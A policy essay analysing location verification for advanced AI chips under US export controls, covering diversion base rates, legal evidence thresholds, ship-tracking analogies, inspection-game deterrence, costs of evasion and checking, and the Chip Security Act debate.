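Someone might also plant evidence. Anyone who controls part of an honest company's network route, such as an internet provider or a government, could delay the company's replies. A hostile state could slow replies from hundreds of foreign data centres to keep investigators busy. Faking a cloned identity is harder because the attacker needs the chip's key, but a previous owner or a dishonest technician might have had a chance to copy it. Serial-number stickers are much easier to misuse. A smuggler could send investigators to the wrong firm by putting an honest company's serial number on a diverted server.

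Inspections can produce false evidence too. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, in-person checks are often left to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell. The article also cites a New York Times report that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. A passed inspection is therefore stronger evidence when the inspector has nothing to gain from the sale.

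### How many chips are diverted in the first place?

Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted that claim with reports of open sales in Shenzhen and $1 billion worth of chips smuggled in three months. At the December 2026 hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia still calls the amount "a drop in the bucket" and puts diversion at under 0.5% of controlled products in recent court cases.

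Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Scaling its 90% range the same way gives roughly 1.3% to 7%. The table applies the two tests from the example to each base rate.

| Base rate | Slow reply: chance of diversion | Cloned identity: chance of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (upper limit of Nvidia's figure) | 8% | 91% |
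| 1.3% (low end, Epoch AI) | 19% | 96% |
| 3% (median, Epoch AI) | 36% | 98% |
| 7% (high end, Epoch AI) | 58% | 99% |

The dispute therefore matters a great deal when the evidence is weak, but very little when it is strong. If Nvidia is right, about 1 in 12 slow chips has been diverted, whereas at the top of Epoch AI's range, most of them have.

Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000.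 Nvidia says it has since counted every Megaspeed GPU, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 were diverted.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Allegations about chips leaving the legal supply chain led to a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and reports about sellers in China led to about 700,000. The two results roughly agree, which is reassuring. Their agreement with other published estimates is less reassuring because those estimates share a source. CNAS estimated 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also based much of its resale model on the CNAS work.

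None of these figures is quite the base rate a regulator needs. Most measure computing power instead of the number of chips, and all average over very different owners. The rate is presumably close to zero in a large American cloud company's own data centres and much higher among new resellers with no obvious customers. Using a separate rate for each kind of owner would make the results more accurate, but if inspectors then visit only small companies in South-East Asia, they will find smuggling only there, and the findings will seem to confirm the high rate they started with.

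### What each legal step requires

The evidence needed depends on what the authorities want to do. Under US export rules, the first threshold is a "red flag", an abnormal circumstance that suggests a product may be going to the wrong place, user or use. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* says exporters have a duty to inquire into a red flag. If they cannot explain it and go ahead anyway, they risk being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

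Under the regulations, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability", which officials may infer if someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. The regulations do not set a percentage. A slow reply with a 27% chance of diversion would probably count as a red flag but fall short of knowledge. A chipmaker would find it hard to ignore a confirmed clone. FinIntegrity, discussing BIS guidance for banks, notes that some red flags may constitute knowledge by themselves.

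These rules also affect what a chipmaker can do after a failed check. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server builders are not liable for what later resellers do unless they have knowledge of the planned diversion. But BIS warns companies about servicing or upgrading a product whose licence history is in doubt. If Nvidia received responses under one chip's identity from both Tokyo and Shanghai, it could not safely ignore the result and keep repairing the chip.

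A company also can't protect itself by avoiding bad information. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and usually treats a policy of doing it as an aggravating factor. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "a willful blindness" after questioning him in private. No court has endorsed that accusation, and Nvidia denies breaking export rules.

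People can also disagree about whether something is a red flag. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON, the Bangkok company that bought the servers in the Super Micro case, lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is "not a 'red flag' to be feared", since start-ups can use the servers to raise money for the space. Nvidia is in effect claiming that many honest customers buy chips before they have somewhere to put them, which would make the likelihood ratio small. That may be true of a modest order, but BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists as a red flag a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space.

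The table lists the main steps. The last two columns are judgements about each trace on its own, since no published case appears to have tested such evidence for an AI chip.

| Step | What it requires | Slow reply | Cloned identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter must inquire | A red flag | Probably enough | Enough |
| BIS suspends or revokes a licence | No fixed level of proof; BIS can act without notice | Possible, but harsh | Probably enough |
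| BIS adds a company to the Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that it threatens US security or foreign-policy interests | Unlikely | Perhaps, if linked to the company |
| Civil penalty | More likely than not that the company broke the rules | Not enough | Perhaps, if linked to the company |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a wilful violation | Not enough | Not enough |

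According to its 2025 guidance, BIS may put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US interests "even where no violation" of the export rules has occurred. A civil penalty requires a violation, though for most offences BIS need not show intent. The maximum is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must first get the defendant into court, which may mean extraditing a foreign smuggler.

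Several weak pieces of evidence can together be enough. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $140 million over exports to China. NYU's *From peanuts to elephant sized penalties* (2025), a post by a compliance consultant, lists what gave Cadence reason to know that one customer was an alias for a Chinese military university. The customer's address closely matched one on the university's campus. Some of Cadence's employees in China used the customer's abbreviation together with the university's Chinese name. Technicians installed hardware on university sites, and finance staff could find no internet presence for the customer. The authorities did not allege that the company's only export-control officer knew any of this, but they could combine what different employees knew. The customer's written promise to obey the rules did not help Cadence.

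A chipmaker could easily end up in the same position, with timing results in one department, warranty claims in another and doubts about the customer in a third. But Cadence settled with BIS and pleaded guilty in the criminal case, so no court had to decide whether the facts against it would have been enough at trial.

The reporting threshold also matters. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, says companies would notify the authorities only if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill's March 2026 text goes further and covers any chip for which the mechanism cannot rule out diversion to a destination of concern. In the worked example, this broader duty could produce 6,700 reports from slow replies, including 1,800 about diverted chips. A company that reported only cloned identities would send about 410 reports, including 400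 about diverted chips. BIS would therefore miss many diverted chips if it asked only for strong evidence.

### Using machine records in court

American courts routinely accept machine records, but whoever offers them has to show that the process behind them produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify this in writing, so there is usually no need to call a witness just to explain the system. A landmark operator would want to keep the random number, the chip's signature, the raw timings, the software version and proof that the clock was accurate, because a dashboard that shows only "failed" would be much less useful.

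The rule against hearsay is a limited obstacle because it applies to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An agent had recorded GPS coordinates, and the prosecution showed a satellite image on which Google Earth had marked them. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, because the program had placed it, and that doubts about its accuracy were a matter of authentication.

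A location typed in by the owner is different because it is a person's statement, even when it appears in a signed Fleet Intelligence report. An owner could not rely on that report to prove where the chips were. But prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own statements against them, and a false location could help show intent. If the false location reached BIS in an export document, it could itself be a violation.

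An expert would probably have to explain how to infer a chip's distance from the delay in its reply. Judges deciding whether to admit such testimony consider whether anyone has tested the method and whether it has a known error rate. The physics is easy to defend, because no reply travels faster than light. The argument that a slow reply indicates diversion is much weaker until someone measures how often AI chips that haven't been diverted reply slowly.

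Even a perfect record identifies only the chip and doesn't show who broke the law. If a signed reply proves that a chip is in Shanghai, the registered owner may have smuggled it, sold it lawfully to someone who smuggled it, or lost it to a thief. Prosecutors need sales contracts, payments, messages or witnesses to connect the chip to a person.

### What ship tracking has taught courts and regulators

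Sanctions officials have years of experience with a similar problem at sea. Most large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) so that other ships can avoid them. Smugglers switch off the transmitter or broadcast false positions. AIS is easier to fake than a landmark check, because the position normally comes from the ship's own satellite receiver and nobody authenticates the message.

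In May 2020 the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard jointly warned the shipping industry about ships that switch off or manipulate their Automatic Identification System (AIS) signals. They treated gaps and manipulated signals as warning signs that companies should investigate, but recognised that a ship may go silent because reception is poor or for safety. International rules let a captain switch AIS off where leaving it on might endanger the ship, for instance in waters with pirates.

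Officials have used AIS manipulation to support sanctions, normally along with other evidence. When the US Treasury sanctioned 35 companies and ships over Iranian oil in December 2024, it described a fleet that manipulated tracking systems, used false documents and kept changing ships' names and flags. Since 2023 the European Union has gone further by closing its ports to ships carrying restricted Russian oil if the authorities have reasonable cause to suspect that the ships illegally switched off AIS on the way. It can do this because the ships were already required to transmit.

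In court, a gap in transmissions has been most useful as a guide to where to look for other evidence. The tanker *Courageous* stopped transmitting its location for about four months in 2019, which made its voyage suspicious. US prosecutors said satellite images from that period showed it transferring more than $1.5 million worth of oil to a North Korean ship and travelling to the North Korean port of Nampo. A New York federal court ordered the tanker's forfeiture in 2021.

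Research on AIS also shows that a crew may have done nothing illegal even when an analyst has ruled out bad reception and correctly concluded that the crew switched the system off. In a 2022 paper in *Science Advances*, Heather Welch and colleagues identified more than 55,000 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when fishing vessels seemed to have switched off AIS deliberately. These gaps hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity. Some were near waters known for illegal fishing, but crews also switch off AIS to hide good fishing grounds from competitors or to avoid pirates.

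A false position is also unreliable proof of guilt. In 2019 C4ADS reported 9,883 suspected cases of satellite-navigation spoofing in Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. The crews were victims of someone else's interference, so an investigator who assumed that every ship with an impossible position was hiding something would have accused many innocent captains.

In June 2021, AIS ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing to within a few kilometres of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Someone had apparently invented the track, and the webcams could expose it because the forger did not control them. Signed replies would make the same trick harder with AI chips, since anyone who wanted a chip to seem to answer from Shanghai would need the chip's key or a way to relay challenges to the chip. But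 someone who only wanted to make a chip in its declared location look suspicious could still delay its replies.

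## Why might a regulator want a check that can be beaten?

IAPS expects motivated and sophisticated adversaries to get around location checks on AI chips, but still recommends them. It compares the checks to an email spam filter, which stops most crude spam but lets some cleverer messages through. Avellar and Grunewald also think a check is useful if it makes export controls more expensive to evade.

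The comparison with spam is imperfect because a spam message that gets through does little damage, while an owner who beats a location check could move thousands of chips. The check's value depends on how much cheating costs and how the regulator uses the results. A beatable check could still help inspectors decide where to go, make smuggling less profitable and prompt other checks that are harder to fool.

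### Choosing which sites to visit

Suppose a regulator oversees 400 declared sites, owners have diverted chips from 10 of them, and there is money for 20 visits a year. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the regulator chooses sites at random, the visits will on average find half a diversion:

20 × 10/400 = 0.5

In about 60% of years, inspectors would not visit any of the ten. Now suppose a location check flags 40 sites, including 8 of the 10. If the regulator makes all 20 visits to flagged sites, the average rises to four:

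20 × 8/40 = 4

To find four with random visits, the regulator would need to make 160 of them.

The check in this example misses two of the ten diversions, and 32 of the 40 sites it flags are honest. It is still useful because one flagged site in five has lost chips, compared with one in 40 overall. Even if replica servers fooled inspectors half the time, visits to flagged sites would find an average of 2 diversions, eight times the 0.25 found by visiting sites at random.

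Owners who learn to beat the check are a bigger problem. If six of the eight flagged smugglers found a way to pass, the regulator would have 34 flagged sites, two of them with missing chips. Visiting 20 of those sites would find 1.2 smugglers on average, still more than twice as many as random visits would. But if all ten smugglers passed, a regulator who visited only flagged sites would find none of them.

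Keeping a few visits for sites that passed is cheap insurance. With 15 visits to flagged sites and five to the others, the average in the original example falls only from four to about three:

15 × 8/40 + 5 × 2/360 ≈ 3.03

### Making smuggling unprofitable

A check can also deter smugglers by making their business more expensive or riskier. Smuggling N chips pays, on average, if

N(g − c) > F + qL

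Here g is the gain per chip, c the cost of tampering per chip, F the fixed cost of setting up the tampering, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss if caught. Suppose a smuggler gains $10,000 per chip, spends $2,000 per chip and $5 million in fixed costs on tampering, and has a 20% chance of losing $20 million. The break-even point is

($5 million + 0.2 × $20 million) ÷ ($10,000 − $2,000) = 1,125 chips

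Someone with 500 chips would lose $5 million on average and should give up the idea, while someone with 10,000 would make $71 million. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Break-even point | Average profit on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,125 chips | $71 million |
| Fixed cost doubles to $10 million | 1,750 chips | $66 million |
| Chance of getting caught doubles to 40% | 1,625 chips | $67 million |
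| Cost per chip rises to $8,000 | 4,500 chips | $11 million |
| Cost per chip rises to $10,000 | Never | Loss of $9 million |

A fixed cost of beating the check stops small smugglers, but a large smuggler can spread that cost over many chips. If the loss from getting caught is also fixed, only a higher cost per chip can stop a large smuggler.

If the loss grows with the number of chips, however, the risk of getting caught adds a cost to each chip. Suppose the authorities could also seize the chips, worth $37,500 each. A 20% chance of seizure would add $7,500 to the expected cost of each chip and raise the break-even point to 18,000 chips. A fine based on the value of the sale would have a similar effect.

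US officials can't seize chips in Shanghai, though, or collect much from an empty shell company. With nothing to lose, the smuggler in the example breaks even at 625 chips, whatever the chance of getting caught.

The gain per chip also depends on policy. If China could lawfully buy equally good chips, smuggled ones would fetch a smaller premium. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location verification "only makes sense" if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted it would care for much longer. Congress has since moved towards tighter controls, but a later government could relax them again.

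### What cheating costs, and what checking costs

Dark fibre is cheap compared with a large shipment of chips. IAPS estimates that a single strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk. That is about $94,000 to $1.4 million a year, which the gain on 10 to 140 chips would cover. One line can carry the replies from every chip at a site, so the cost barely depends on the number of chips. IAPS calls its prices gross estimates and adds that many likely adversaries already have access to some dark fibre, so the extra traffic would cost them almost nothing.

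At the same rates, 850 miles of fibre from Shanghai to Osaka would cost roughly $1 million to $15 million a year. A large smuggler could pay that, but the chip would still fail the 5 ms test because light takes too long to travel that far through glass. Well-placed landmarks therefore provide more protection than the price of fibre does.

Extracting keys from chips is different because the owner has to do it to each chip. In the earlier illustration, an attack that destroyed one chip in five added about $9,400 to the cost of each survivor. That would leave the smuggler only $600 of the $10,000 gain and raise the break-even point to 15,000 chips. But if someone found a software flaw that exposed the keys, the cost per chip could fall to almost nothing. Cheating is free if the owner types in the location, as with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

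Published estimates of the regulator's costs differ by more than a factor of ten. IAPS based its total of under $1 million on "extremely tentative" figures of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each landmark server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. For 36 servers over three years, that comes to between $270,000 and $810,000.

Avellar and Grunewald's later estimate is up to $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Transformer breaks the landmark cost down into 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. This estimate assumes several times as many servers than the earlier one, each costing roughly 4 to 12 times as much to run. Neither source explains the higher price per server. A demonstration on H100 chips used rented Google servers, so a regulator may not need to buy its own.

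Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, is only $125 per chip when spread over 100,000 chips. In the triage example, the check also saved the regulator 140 visits, so at $2.5 million a year it would pay for itself if each visit cost more than about $18,000, and at $12.5 million if each cost more than about $89,000. However, the estimates leave out the staff needed to follow up flags, and a regulator that can't afford inspectors would gain little from a longer list of suspicious sites.

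Location pings also compare well with the other methods the Chip Security Act would allow. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found pings the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade.

### Telling owners how often inspectors will come

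In the formula, the chance of getting caught is fixed, but regulators and smugglers respond to each other. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, originally for arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation they may want to break. Ideally, the inspector finds a scheme that makes people obey the law.

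Take the owner at the break-even point, with 1,125 chips. Smuggling them would bring in $4 million after tampering costs, and getting caught would cost $20 million. Assume for simplicity that an inspection always discovers the diversion. The owner then does better by smuggling only if the chance of an inspection is below 20%.

If neither side knows what the other will do, neither can always make the same choice. If owners always obeyed, the regulator would stop inspecting to save money, and owners would then start smuggling. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects 20% of the time, and owners smuggle just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. If an inspection cost $50,000 and discovering a diversion was worth $1 million to the regulator, owners would smuggle 5% of the time.

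Now suppose the regulator publicly commits to inspecting 21% of the time. The owner's expected loss from smuggling is 0.21 × $20 million = $4.2 million, more than the $4 million gain, so the owner obeys. The regulator inspects about as often as before, but smuggling falls from 5% to zero. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy and sticking to it.

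Sticking to the policy may be difficult, because if it works, inspectors find nothing and someone will propose cutting their budget. A legal minimum number of visits would make the promise more believable. In the abstract of a talk on games with a limited number of inspections, von Stengel notes that commitment brings about legal behaviour only as long as inspections remain. A regulator that has used all 20 visits by September should therefore at least keep this from owners.

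Random visits alone would not deter the owner in this example. With 20 visits to 400 sites, each site has a 5% chance of a visit, far below the 20% needed. The location check flags eight in ten diverted sites, and inspectors can visit half of the flagged sites with the same 20 visits. A smuggler who doesn't tamper therefore faces a 40% chance of a visit.

The smuggler can respond by paying to beat the check. The site then looks honest, so it gets flagged about 8% of the time, as honest sites do, and has a 4% chance of a visit. That chance is slightly lower than under random visits, which is another reason to inspect some sites that pass.

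| Regulator's and smuggler's choices | Chance of a visit | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| No location check, random visits | 5% | 100 chips |
| Visits to flagged sites, no tampering | 40% | 800 chips |
| Visits to flagged sites, successful tampering | 4% | About 730 chips |

Even though the smuggler can beat the check, the smallest scheme worth attempting has grown from 100 chips to about 730. This comparison uses the same gains, losses and tampering costs as before, and includes only discovery through visits. It also assumes that smugglers know the odds and care about average profits. Some will be overconfident, and others will fear prison more than any sum of money could reflect.

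### From a failed ping to an inspection

A failed timing check is weak evidence by itself, but it can help the regulator decide when to use a more expensive method. In the layered system that Avellar and Grunewald propose, remote video would also regularly confirm the timing results, and inspectors would save site visits for high-risk exports and anomalies.

Remote video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. Someone could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one, or show the auditor a room full of dummies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several precautions:

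- The auditor controls the encrypted video connection.
- Each fixed camera has a key that identifies it, and at least one other camera watches it.
- During a walkthrough, the auditor asks for things staff could not have prepared, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

These precautions make the video harder to fake, but a genuine video of a dummy server would still pass. The auditor could have the GPUs on display sign a new random number, as in a site visit, but it is hard to confirm remotely that the signature isn't coming from a GPU elsewhere.

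Random return requests test the chip itself. The owner gets a day or two to send a specific chip to a US embassy or similar office. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. They also propose keeping a reserve of chips to lend to owners during the test, and starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

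A small number of requests can expose a large diversion. Suppose a company has moved 200 of its 1,000 chips to Shanghai. If the regulator asks for ten chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If only 20 of the 1,000 chips were missing, ten requests would have an 18% chance of finding at least one, and 50 requests would have about a 64% chance.

A smuggler with a cooperative buyer could still meet the deadline by flying one chip from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur within a day. Asking for several chips at once makes this harder, because the buyer would have to keep taking working servers apart. Embassy staff would also need training and secure storage to recognise replicas and moved labels. Return requests are hard to combine with the sealed enclosures that some engineers propose, since the owner would have to break a seal to remove a chip.

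Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could hand some of this work to exporters or accredited auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. Independent auditors would be better for suspicious sites, because exporters profit from the sale.

Layering checks works best when they fail for different reasons. An owner with a stolen key can pass a timing check but can't send back a chip that has gone. Forged shipping papers, by contrast, may fool both the exporter and the inspector who relies on them. Avellar and Grunewald also point to the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which they blame partly on the agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of facilities. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. A chip regulator would similarly need information about buyers and undeclared sites,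 because a ping can only test chips the regulator knows about.

### Could a weak check do harm?

A weak check can be worse than none if people trust it too much. Some supporters already overstate what the method can do. *The Chip Security Act* (GeoComply and the American Security Fund, 2026) calls it "physically impossible" for an owner to make a chip look nearer to a server than it really is. That is true only if the regulator uses the speed of light in a vacuum and nobody has copied the chip's key. GeoComply sells location technology and could benefit from a law that increases demand for it.

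Large enrolment figures can also create false confidence in a check. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the 100,000 GPUs Nvidia's software covers show how widespread it is, not how well it works against diversion. A regulator could guard against this by hiring people to attack the check, publishing how often they succeed, and continuing to inspect sites that pass.

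False confidence would matter most if the government approved more exports because of the check. Supporters see this as a benefit. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS must otherwise choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. But if a check halved the share of chips diverted and exports doubled as a result, the number of diverted chips would stay the same:

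2% of 100,000 = 1% of 200,000 = 2,000

That might still be worthwhile for the United States because honest customers would get twice as many chips, but it would not reduce China's supply.

Another objection is that checking chips could make them less secure. Nvidia argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that hackers and other attackers would benefit if chips had backdoors or kill switches. The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. But Nvidia accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user" in the same post, and a location check could be software.

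CAIS Action Fund replies that timing checks would use the chips' existing ability to sign messages, and could not read customers' data or switch chips off. It also quotes a passage of the bill that rules out requiring a kill switch. This answers the comparison with the Clipper Chip, but some risk remains, because any software that communicates with outside servers can have bugs. The Nvidia monitoring tool that exposed the 32 chips on China Telecom's network had a serious security flaw. A program that only receives a number and returns a signature would at least be small enough for outsiders to examine thoroughly.

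It is also harder for Nvidia to insist on "optional" software now that it requires cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The remaining dispute is mostly about who decides what software is necessary.

### Adversaries and chips beyond its reach

The chance of discovery won't deter a state that doesn't mind being discovered. IAPS replies that even such a state would have to build and maintain a way to fake locations, and would sometimes make a mistake that let regulators act against its suppliers. The formula supports only part of this reply. The extra cost adds to deterrence, but a government that wants chips for its military may value them far above the market price.

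The check could have more effect on the people the state depends on. Resellers, freight companies and data-centre staff in third countries could lose their businesses or their freedom, so a state might find fewer of them willing to help or have to pay them more. Once the chips arrive, however, a location check cannot stop them working. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would reveal where chips are but not disable diverted ones. Operating licences could disable them, but would require the controls Nvidia objects to.

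Trade associations argued that the bill was impractical because many data centres have no internet connection. CAIS Action Fund answers that these sites could use on-site audits or company certifications instead. Those options would suit an honest owner, but a smuggler would also choose them because they are easier to evade. A regulator could make offline sites accept more unannounced visits, so that going offline is never the easiest way to avoid scrutiny. IAPS's proposal would also require owners to report when they resell chips or take them out of service.

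Location checks can't address rented computing power, which IAPS explicitly excludes from its proposal. Under the November 2026 rules, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that serve countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the Commerce Department authority over rented computing power.

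Stopping smuggling arguably achieves little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips. But a government that restricts rentals would need location checks more, because smuggling would become more attractive. If the gain per smuggled chip rose from $10,000 to $20,000, the break-even point in the main example would fall from 1,125 chips to 500.

### Lost sales and the burden on honest owners

The chip industry's main public objection is about trust. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned in March that rushing into legislation risked "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies" (SIA, 2026). Transformer reported a related worry that foreign governments might reject tracked American chips and buy from China's Huawei instead, although Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale.

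Supporters say the realistic alternative to a beatable check is often no sale. IAPS thinks checks could reduce the need for country-wide bans or licence requirements. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies told congressional leaders the bill would "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions".

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain. The association represents companies that sell chips, and Nvidia said in July that proposed limits on shipments to South-East Asia could have "a material impact on our business". CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The six companies that back the bill expect it to increase their sales. CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the bill. Transformer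 quotes James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, in favour of the technology, and discloses that the institute gives money to its publisher.

None of them has published a measurement of how many sales a location requirement would prevent or create. Nvidia's new rule for foreign cloud companies will provide some evidence. If those companies keep buying, customers evidently tolerate monitoring when chips are scarce, though they might not once they have a good alternative.

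The industry's complaint that the technology is untested is more persuasive. CAIS Action Fund points out that trade associations demand proof "at a global deployment scale" while opposing the deployment that could provide it. The criticism is fair, but prototypes on H100 chips don't show how often honest owners would fail or how well the check resists attempts to beat it. A trial in a few countries could measure both before any penalties depended on the results. Supporters have reason to want one soon. Dorsey (2026) complains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that "we have no idea where" advanced chips go.

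Some honest owners would be inspected however the regulator chose which sites to visit. In the triage example, an average of 16 of the 20 visits to flagged sites would go to owners who had done nothing wrong. If the regulator chose the 20 sites at random, the average would be 19.5, so the location check would spare honest owners a few inspections.

The check also concentrates inspections on fewer data centres. One near a border or with a poor internet connection could fail every year through no fault of its own, while its competitors had no inspections at all. The regulator could put a landmark closer to such a site, or inspect it once and use its normal timings as a baseline. A landmark at $25,000 a year would probably cost less than repeated visits, and the owner would no longer have to keep proving that the chips had not moved.
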